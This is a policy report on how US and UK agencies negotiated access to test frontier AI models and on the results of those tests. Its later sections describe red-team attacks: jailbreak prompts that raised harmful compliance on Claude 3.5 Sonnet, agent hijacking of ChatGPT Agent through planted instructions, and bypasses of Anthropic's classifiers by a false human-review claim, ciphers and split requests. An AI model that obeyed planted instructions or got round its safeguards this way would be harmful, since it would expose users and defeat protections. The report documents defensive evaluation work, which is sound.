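# How national AI policy documents become agreements to test frontier AI models

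## What lies between a policy document and a model test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, several governments have tried to find out for themselves what the models can do, such as whether one could help an amateur make a chemical weapon or could break into a computer network on its own. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. Evaluations may measure a model's abilities, its behaviour, or the strength of its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model to the public.

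In July 2025 the US government published an AI Action Plan that recommended evaluating frontier models for risks to national security. But the government did not have the models, because American developers keep the weights of their frontier models, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, on servers they control. No federal statute required developers to hand over the weights, or even to let officials query a model before release. Most other governments have no such power either. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. No British law entitled the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to Mythos, but it was the only government body outside the United States to obtain the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting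 for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing, where the US road safety agency crashes vehicles with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. An agency can buy the cars it tests, but an evaluator has to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model.

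### What each kind of document can order

A national strategy or action plan does not bind companies. It sets out a government's aims and recommends steps, and an agency usually acts once a minister or secretary has turned a recommendation into an instruction. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026 by NIST, the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, gives an example. NIST's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers to reflect the Action Plan and the secretary of commerce's directives. The centre still needed the developers to sign, because the plan and the directives alone would not have given it any models to test.

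An executive order is a binding instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only where Congress has already given the president some power over that company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks that Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on cyber-capable models, gave to agencies, most with deadlines of 30 or 60 days. The order invited developers to take part, and the report notes that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline. An executive order provides no new money, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Presidential memoranda have much the same reach and limitations.

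A statute can put duties on companies directly, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it. The European Union did this with its AI Act. Britain so far has not. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that the government had announced no mandatory pre-deployment testing, though the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

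Lawmakers who want mandatory testing have to settle in advance questions that voluntary agreements can leave open. For example, eWeek points out that they would have to define whether a test covers only the base model or an agent, which is a model working with tools, passwords and network access. NIST presents the flexibility of its agreements as a way to keep up with rapid advances in AI. This flexibility is useful because the systems being tested change every few months, but it also leaves developers free to refuse.

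### The forms of agreement

The loosest common form of agreement is the memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of how two parties intend to cooperate. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a typical example. It runs for 36 months, creates no financial commitments and is, in its own words, "voluntary, not legally binding". Most of it concerns matters other than testing, such as a version of Google's Gemini model for English schools and AI tools for British scientists. Google DeepMind does agree to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the memorandum specifies no number of days or model version and provides no remedy if the company does not give access.

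A former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investment writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that government lawyers insist on "will" or "shall" in such texts. Companies that "believe" they "should" do something have made no promise that anyone could later show they broke. By law, the committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Using the right verb is not enough to make a text binding, however. The British memorandum uses "will" throughout, but the general terms at the end take away its legal effect.

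American agencies can use a firmer instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool resources for joint research. *Title 15, §3710a*, reproduced on the legal site PolicyRisk, lets agencies authorize their laboratory directors to sign such agreements. It also bars the laboratory from disclosing the partner's trade secrets and lets the parties keep results confidential for up to five years. These protections make the agreements attractive to companies with valuable secrets, but the public may wait a long time for the results.

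One such agreement has already produced a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026 on DualChem, which the data company Scale AI developed with the NIST centre (by then renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI). DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy; the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests, which inflates their scores. A government that wants trustworthy results therefore needs to have its own private questions written.

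Non-disclosure terms limit what an evaluator may disclose and to whom. They can appear in any of these arrangements or in a separate contract. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Where a statute already imposes a general duty, a code of practice spells out how companies can show that they meet it. Signatories of the EU's code for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code leaves this word largely undefined. So even under a statute, the developer and the evaluator still have to work out the details of access between them.

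### What a useful evaluation needs

The first requirement for a model test is time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by UK AISI (then the AI Safety Institute), sorts the institute's tests into three tiers. Automated question sets take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two manually trying to draw out abilities that the automated tests missed. The third tier consists of full expert attacks on the model, sometimes with trials that compare people working with and without it, and can take several weeks.

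The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but developers often allow far less. Charnock and colleagues found that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which under AISI's scheme is enough for the lightest tier and little more. Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting the time. A long test can delay a release, and a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators describe a version nobody will use. AISI considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar "proxy" model, but conceded that nobody had yet defined how similar it would have to be.

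Evaluators also want a version of the model without its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is capable of doing so, which matters because attackers regularly find ways around refusals. AISI asked for a "helpful only" model, one that has not learned to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. It also asked to be able to switch filters on and off and to train the model further on AISI's own material. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. This is a lot to ask of a company, because such a model would be useful to a criminal and the company has to trust the evaluator's staff and computers.

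The same worry determines how deeply an evaluator may look inside a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI that Google supported, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internal workings, such as the scores the model gives each possible next word. White-box access opens up everything, including the weights. Deeper access can reveal abilities that questioning alone misses, but it can also expose trade secrets, since a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's architecture from the next-word scores. The paper covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but a developer could lose the same secrets to either.

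Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk, for example by letting evaluators work through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the company's servers. They base this on the research literature and on practice in other industries. They admit that some of the privacy-preserving tools they have in mind are still too inefficient for very large computations, so developers have at least some reason to hesitate over white-box access.

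Tests on weapons raise the opposite problem, because the government holds the secrets. AISI explained that describing in detail how an AI system could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A good set of questions on nuclear or biological weapons is itself dangerous. The staff who write and mark it need security clearances, and the model has to run somewhere that secrecy rules permit, which is why NIST's 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments. If the model instead stays on the developer's servers, the developer could log every question, so AISI sought guarantees that companies would not record its queries.

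All this takes people, money and computing power. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. According to the Associated Press, the American centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Evaluators usually cap the computation a model may use on a task, and AISI's *Blog* reported in mid-2026 that raising the cap changes the measured ability. A poorly funded tester may therefore underestimate the ability of the model the public will get.

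Finally, developers need the findings in time to fix any weaknesses, so AISI wanted to report before a model's release. It also wanted regular technical discussions and the company's internal results, so that it could check its own results against them. Both sides withhold some information. AISI did not want to reveal its full methods, and it was still working out how to tell a company about a finding that touched on national security. It also offered no safety certificate, because it considered the science too young for anyone to declare a model safe based on an evaluation.

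### Six questions for comparing arrangements

Because so much is negotiable, two governments with similar aims can end up with very different tests. Six questions reveal the differences.

1. **Which agency has the task?** A standards body such as NIST and an intelligence agency such as the National Security Agency differ in what they may know and in how readily they publish.

2. **Which risks does the government name?** AISI's list in 2024 ran from chemical, biological and cyber misuse to the manipulation of people's beliefs and systems that act beyond human control. In Washington, the Congressional Research Service sees a shift since the Biden order from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

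3. **What triggers a test?** It may be a planned release, a measured ability, or the amount of computation that went into training. AISI used the last as a rough guide and accepted that it could miss dangerous models. An update after release may matter as much as the release.

4. **What access does the developer give?** Charnock and colleagues propose a scale with three levels, from black-box questioning with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They would reserve the highest for cases such as a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result.

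5. **Who sees the findings?** In Britain they go to AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and the public gets a report on general trends.

6. **What happens if a developer refuses, or a model does badly?** The British memorandum with Google DeepMind has no provision for either event. CNAS advised the White House to have a plan for compulsory testing ready in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

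## The 2023 Biden order and the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It dealt with AI across the economy, including hiring, housing and health care. The sections that matter most for testing frontier models are 4.1, which covers evaluation methods, and 4.2, which covers what companies had to tell the government (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

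### What the order required

Section 4.1 gave the secretary of commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to have NIST start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, with a focus on abilities that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines to help developers run their own red-teaming tests, in which testers act as adversaries and look for flaws in a system. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools, which at a minimum had to show whether a model could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to energy supplies and other critical infrastructure.

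Section 4.2 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intention to do so. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

The order defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards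 in the released version did not exempt it.

A company cannot know before training whether its model will meet a definition like this, so the order added a threshold that companies could calculate in advance, to apply until the Commerce Department set a better one. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. A cluster of that capacity could reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days at full speed.

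Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report results only from tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence real or virtual events.

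Section 4.2 did not give officials access to the models. The government could learn what a company had found about its own model but could not check the findings.

### The institute and its two memoranda

Neither section mentions a testing institute or an agreement with a developer. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was set up at NIST after the order to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines. The institute could therefore take on much of the work that section 4.1 assigned to NIST.

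In June 2024, before US AISI had any agreement of its own, Anthropic gave the British institute the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for pre-release testing. The British institute then shared its results with US AISI, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision*.

On 29 August 2024, ten months after the order, US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the agreements "just the start". Each was to give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. The parties would also jointly research how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

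NIST's announcement summarises the memoranda without reproducing them. It does not define a "major new model", give the number of days the institute would have with one, or mention versions without safeguards or what would happen if a company released a model before the institute had finished. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later noted that the agreements did not include all the frontier companies.

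The companies' reasons for signing are less clear. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that they were facing regulatory scrutiny and that California's legislators could vote that week on a bill to regulate AI broadly. The companies may have preferred a voluntary agreement with a federal agency to a state law, though Reuters reported the timing but not this motive. They also stood to benefit from having government specialists look for weaknesses in their models before the public could.

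### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden followed the agreements with a memorandum to his cabinet and the heads of the security agencies on 24 October 2024. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made US AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. It also told the Commerce Department to build a lasting capability to run unclassified tests covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act autonomously. Where appropriate, the tests were also to address risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

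The memorandum gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. This instruction was "subject to private sector cooperation", so companies could decline. FedScoop noted that the institute had already reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed for such tests. The institutes had also examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, two days before the memorandum.

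The memorandum therefore gave the institute no new access to models, but it set rules for who in government would do what with the existing access. US AISI had to share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developer, along with any fixes it thought appropriate before release. At least once a year, it had to send the president a summary of its findings, stating whether it had considered fixes necessary and how well they had worked. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, US AISI was responsible for telling the developer and recommending what to do, but it could not require the developer to act.

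Classified testing went to other agencies. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop a way to quickly test how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, acting mainly through the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal, had the same deadline to develop quick tests for nuclear and radiological risks. Its facilities had to be able to run tests that used classified information about weapons. The department also had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into these facilities quickly and securely.

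Within 180 days, the Energy Department was to complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model. It had to finish within 30 days of receiving the model at the right level of classification, so a slow developer could delay the start. The testers were to examine the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of its abilities. For chemical and biological threats, where classified testing was less developed, the memorandum ordered only a roadmap and a pilot project.

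Any agency that ran or funded tests had to share its results with US AISI within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. A small institute within a standards agency was therefore supposed to receive test results from across the government. But the earliest testing deadline, which gave the National Security Agency and the Energy Department 120 days, fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

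### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 19 November 2024, the American and British institutes published their findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were the first results the two had released from parallel pre-release tests of a model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and interpretations. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

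The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how the model worked as an agent in many of the tests. The evaluators' software sent the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the output in the next message. This continued until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. Staff had first tried the setup on separate practice tasks and fixed any faults that held the model back, since a badly built agent makes a model look less capable than it is.

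The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. This rule makes sense for attacks because a hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. US AISI used 40 public challenges. UK AISI used 47, of which 32 were private, and its experts graded the challenges by the skill required. An "apprentice" challenge, for example, suited someone with one to three years of professional experience.

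The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the British challenges rated at the level of a technically minded non-expert and 36% of those rated at apprentice level. The earlier Sonnet solved 82% and 29%. There were only 14 apprentice challenges, so the gap at that level is a single challenge. None of the models solved any of the three challenges rated at practitioner level or above.

For biology, US AISI used five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection on practical laboratory research. The upgraded Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on laboratory protocols, complex cloning procedures and reading scientific figures. It roughly matched them on data tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only once it could run biology software. Without that software, the testers would have underestimated what an ordinary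 user who had it could do with the model. The questions covered ordinary laboratory work and no knowledge specific to weapons. UK AISI kept its own biological findings private.

The safeguards did badly. UK AISI took an attack prompt it had written for the earlier Sonnet and used it unchanged on the new one. On a public set of harmful requests, the new model complied in 77.8% of single attempts, and with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The attack did not make the model noticeably less capable, since its score on hard science questions stayed at about 60%. A simple template for attacking agents raised compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

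US AISI reached a similar result with a different method. It graded the helpfulness of the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers got the lowest score. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. UK AISI concluded that these safeguards would not reliably stop determined people from getting harmful answers. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

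The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts, but the results only became public four weeks after the release. The institutes warned against reading the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit to release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities in limited time, at a cost well below paying a person to do the same tasks. Users with more time and money would probably get more out of the model.

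### The test of OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. This time they tested biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), so attacks on its safeguards would have shown little about the public version.

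The early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests again. They warned that a version better adapted to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

US AISI had more help from other agencies with this test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian systems, with helping on the cyber evaluation. They read records of the models' attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

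Overall, o1 performed about as well as the models the institutes compared it with. It did better in cryptography, where it solved three public challenges that no other model had solved. In biology it generally matched the best of the others, and it too improved with access to specialist software. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model in each test in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
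|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US AISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber challenges, non-expert level | UK AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber challenges, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% or 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

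The institutes' own publications disagree on o1's figure at apprentice level. The overview gives 36%, below the best comparison model, while the technical report gives 46%, level with that model.

Comparisons between the two tests are also risky. In the first, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine-learning models. A month later, it was one of the comparison models for o1, but the best comparison score in that test was 49%. Either US AISI did not run Sonnet on these tasks again, or Sonnet scored lower the second time. The institutes cautioned that small differences could fall within the margin of error and that the agent's design affects the scores.

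### What survived the rescission

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, about a month after the o1 results came out. According to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of earlier orders.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from companies above the 10^26 threshold. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use the Act in the same way. It also ended the presidential instruction behind NIST's and the Energy Department's work on evaluation methods, although revoking an order does not automatically withdraw guidance that an agency has already published.

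The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic were agreements between the institute and the companies, so they did not depend on the order in this way. The institute's successor later renegotiated them. The voluntary agreements therefore outlasted the compulsory reports, even though the reports had a statutory basis.

Revoking Biden's order did not by itself cancel the October 2024 memorandum, which was a separate document. But a further order from Trump, printed by the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the Biden order. The memorandum appears to have been subject to this review because Biden had issued it to carry out section 4.8 of his order. Trump's order also required the advisers to write an action plan for the new administration's AI policy.

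## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the agreements rewritten to fit it

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Seven weeks earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed NIST's testing centre and given it several of the tasks that the plan would list.

### A new name and a narrower list of risks

On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

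CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the core of the institute's work. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given the institute much the same job, but Lutnick wanted the tests to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The statement does not define the phrase, but Lutnick probably meant to separate dangers that a test can show today from more speculative ones, such as a future system that escapes human control.

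Beyond testing American models, CAISI was to compare American and "adversary" systems, track the use of foreign ones, and look for backdoors (hidden functions that someone can trigger later). It was also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This last task can conflict with testing, because an evaluator who finds a serious danger in an American model also gives foreign governments a reason to regulate it.

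### What the plan recommends on evaluation

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the Action Plan and audits what the administration has done with them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan in an archive of AI policy documents, names CAISI in 16 actions.

| Recommended action | Agencies named |
|---|---|
| Test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers | CAISI leads, with agencies expert in cyber and weapons risks |
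| Test adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, and assess their abilities and adoption | CAISI leads, with national security agencies |
| Build and update national security tests | CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies |
| Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results as appropriate | CAISI |
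| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI, White House offices |
| Publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI |
| Hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations | CAISI |
| Fund research on how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
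| Hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses | Defense, Energy, CAISI, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation |
| Help developers protect their technology against hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies |
| Write standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST including CAISI |
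| Set up a centre for sharing information on AI threats to critical infrastructure | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director |
| Write an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence, consulting Defense and CAISI |
| Include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI, with industry |
| Revise CISA's incident playbooks so that security officers consult CAISI, among others | CISA and other agencies |

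A few more actions concern evaluation without naming CAISI. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation were to develop the science of measuring AI, and the Energy Department and the Foundation were also to pay for secure places to try out new systems. NIST was to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as health care and farming, and to support regulators' trial schemes with its evaluation work. It was also to bring companies and researchers together in its AI Consortium, and to consider turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.

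Agencies can carry out most of this among themselves, but the joint tests in the first row depend on companies that the plan cannot bind. The plan justifies these tests on the grounds that America leads in AI, so the risks in American models probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have. Unlike Biden's 2024 memorandum, the plan sets no deadline for the tests. It also gives no budget for its recommendation to recruit researchers.

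*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the section on national security tests but said the plan's value would depend on how agencies and later executive orders carried it out. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations. CAISI's findings could still lead to regulations, because the plan calls for regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

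### Which risks dropped out

The plan calls for tests covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new kinds of security vulnerability. Biden's 2023 order listed the same weapons except explosives. The plan's list omits the third danger in that order's definition of a powerful model, the ability to evade human control through deception. It also omits self-replication and the risks to civil rights and privacy that Biden's officials had wanted tests to address.

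The plan also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

The plan still includes control of AI systems as a research subject. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It also says that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and for that reason recommends "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. A researcher worried about losing control of an AI system could do useful work under this recommendation, but the plan does not ask CAISI to test American models for loss of control before their release.

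The plan made political bias a subject for testing, but only in Chinese models. For American models, it relied on purchasing rules that would limit the government to buying from developers who ensure that their language models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, more than nine months after the plan, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the older partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated as the August 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, so CAISI had agreements with five developers. The announcement does not mention Meta.

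Most of the published terms correspond to a line in the plan.

| Term announced in May 2026 | Closest line in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Government tests of models before and after release | Test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers |
| Evaluators from other agencies may take part | Work with agencies that know cyber and weapons risks |
| Targeted research | Develop the science of evaluation; build and update national security tests |
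| Support for testing in classified environments | Advance agencies' use of classified computing |
| Information-sharing and voluntary product improvements | Share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector as appropriate |
| A clear understanding of international AI competition | Assess American and adversary systems and the state of competition |
| Models with reduced or removed safeguards | None |
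| Flexible drafting | None |

The plan does not mention testing before release, a term CAISI inherited from the 2024 memoranda. Supplying models with fewer safeguards also has a precedent under Biden, in the 2024 test of o1. The plan gave the agreements their purpose, but some of the terms that matter most to an evaluator came from earlier practice.

The change is clearer for classified testing, which the new agreements allow alongside unclassified testing. Lutnick's statement had CAISI lead only unclassified evaluations, and Biden's memorandum had assigned classified ones to other agencies. Specialists from other agencies can now join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. NIST does not explain who leads a classified test or whose computers it runs on.

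NIST has not published the agreements. Its announcement omits their duration, the number of days CAISI has with a model, how officials store a company's data, and who must approve publication of a result. It also omits the legal form, which could be a memorandum like those of 2024 or a cooperative research agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the renegotiation gave CAISI more or less access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

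According to the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The figure also includes tests made after release, and NIST does not break it down by developer, model or year. It shows that the centre was busy, since the two joint reports of 2024 had covered only one model each, but it does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them.

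### What the tests changed in two companies' products

Some evidence of such changes comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025, when the original agreements were still in place, almost eight months before NIST announced the new ones.

In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

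CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because the product had other protections. Its staff then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The combined attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report.

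A question set like those used on o1 would probably have missed this attack, because devising it required people who understood both ordinary software flaws and the weaknesses of language models. CAISI appears to have found the flaws after the public had begun using the product. Early access helped, but the right to keep testing after release seems to have mattered at least as much.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect attempts to get harmful answers out of a model. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. One attack bypassed the classifiers entirely by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Other attacks disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking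 pieces.

Anthropic patched the weakness that the false note had exposed. It restructured its whole safeguard system in response to a "universal jailbreak", a single method of attack that works for many different harmful requests. The jailbreak encoded the exchange in a way that the classifiers did not recognise, and a patch would have left similar attacks possible.

Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents and lists of prohibited requests. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. From these they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, and build on it in the next one. Criminals do not normally have that information, so some of these attacks would have been much harder to find from outside.

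Both accounts are selective, since each company chose what to report about its own product. Anthropic does not separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, so readers cannot tell how much of the redesign was due to CAISI. The work OpenAI describes on strengthening its biological safeguards was UK AISI's. Anthropic also says it was still using one automated attack to improve its defences, so that weakness may not have been fixed. Still, OpenAI's account is specific enough to show that a voluntary test can quickly lead to a fix.

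### Chinese models, which CAISI can test without an agreement

The plan's recommendations on Chinese models were easier to carry out. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download a model and run it on its own servers without asking anyone. The developer cannot limit the testing time or keep the result private.

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

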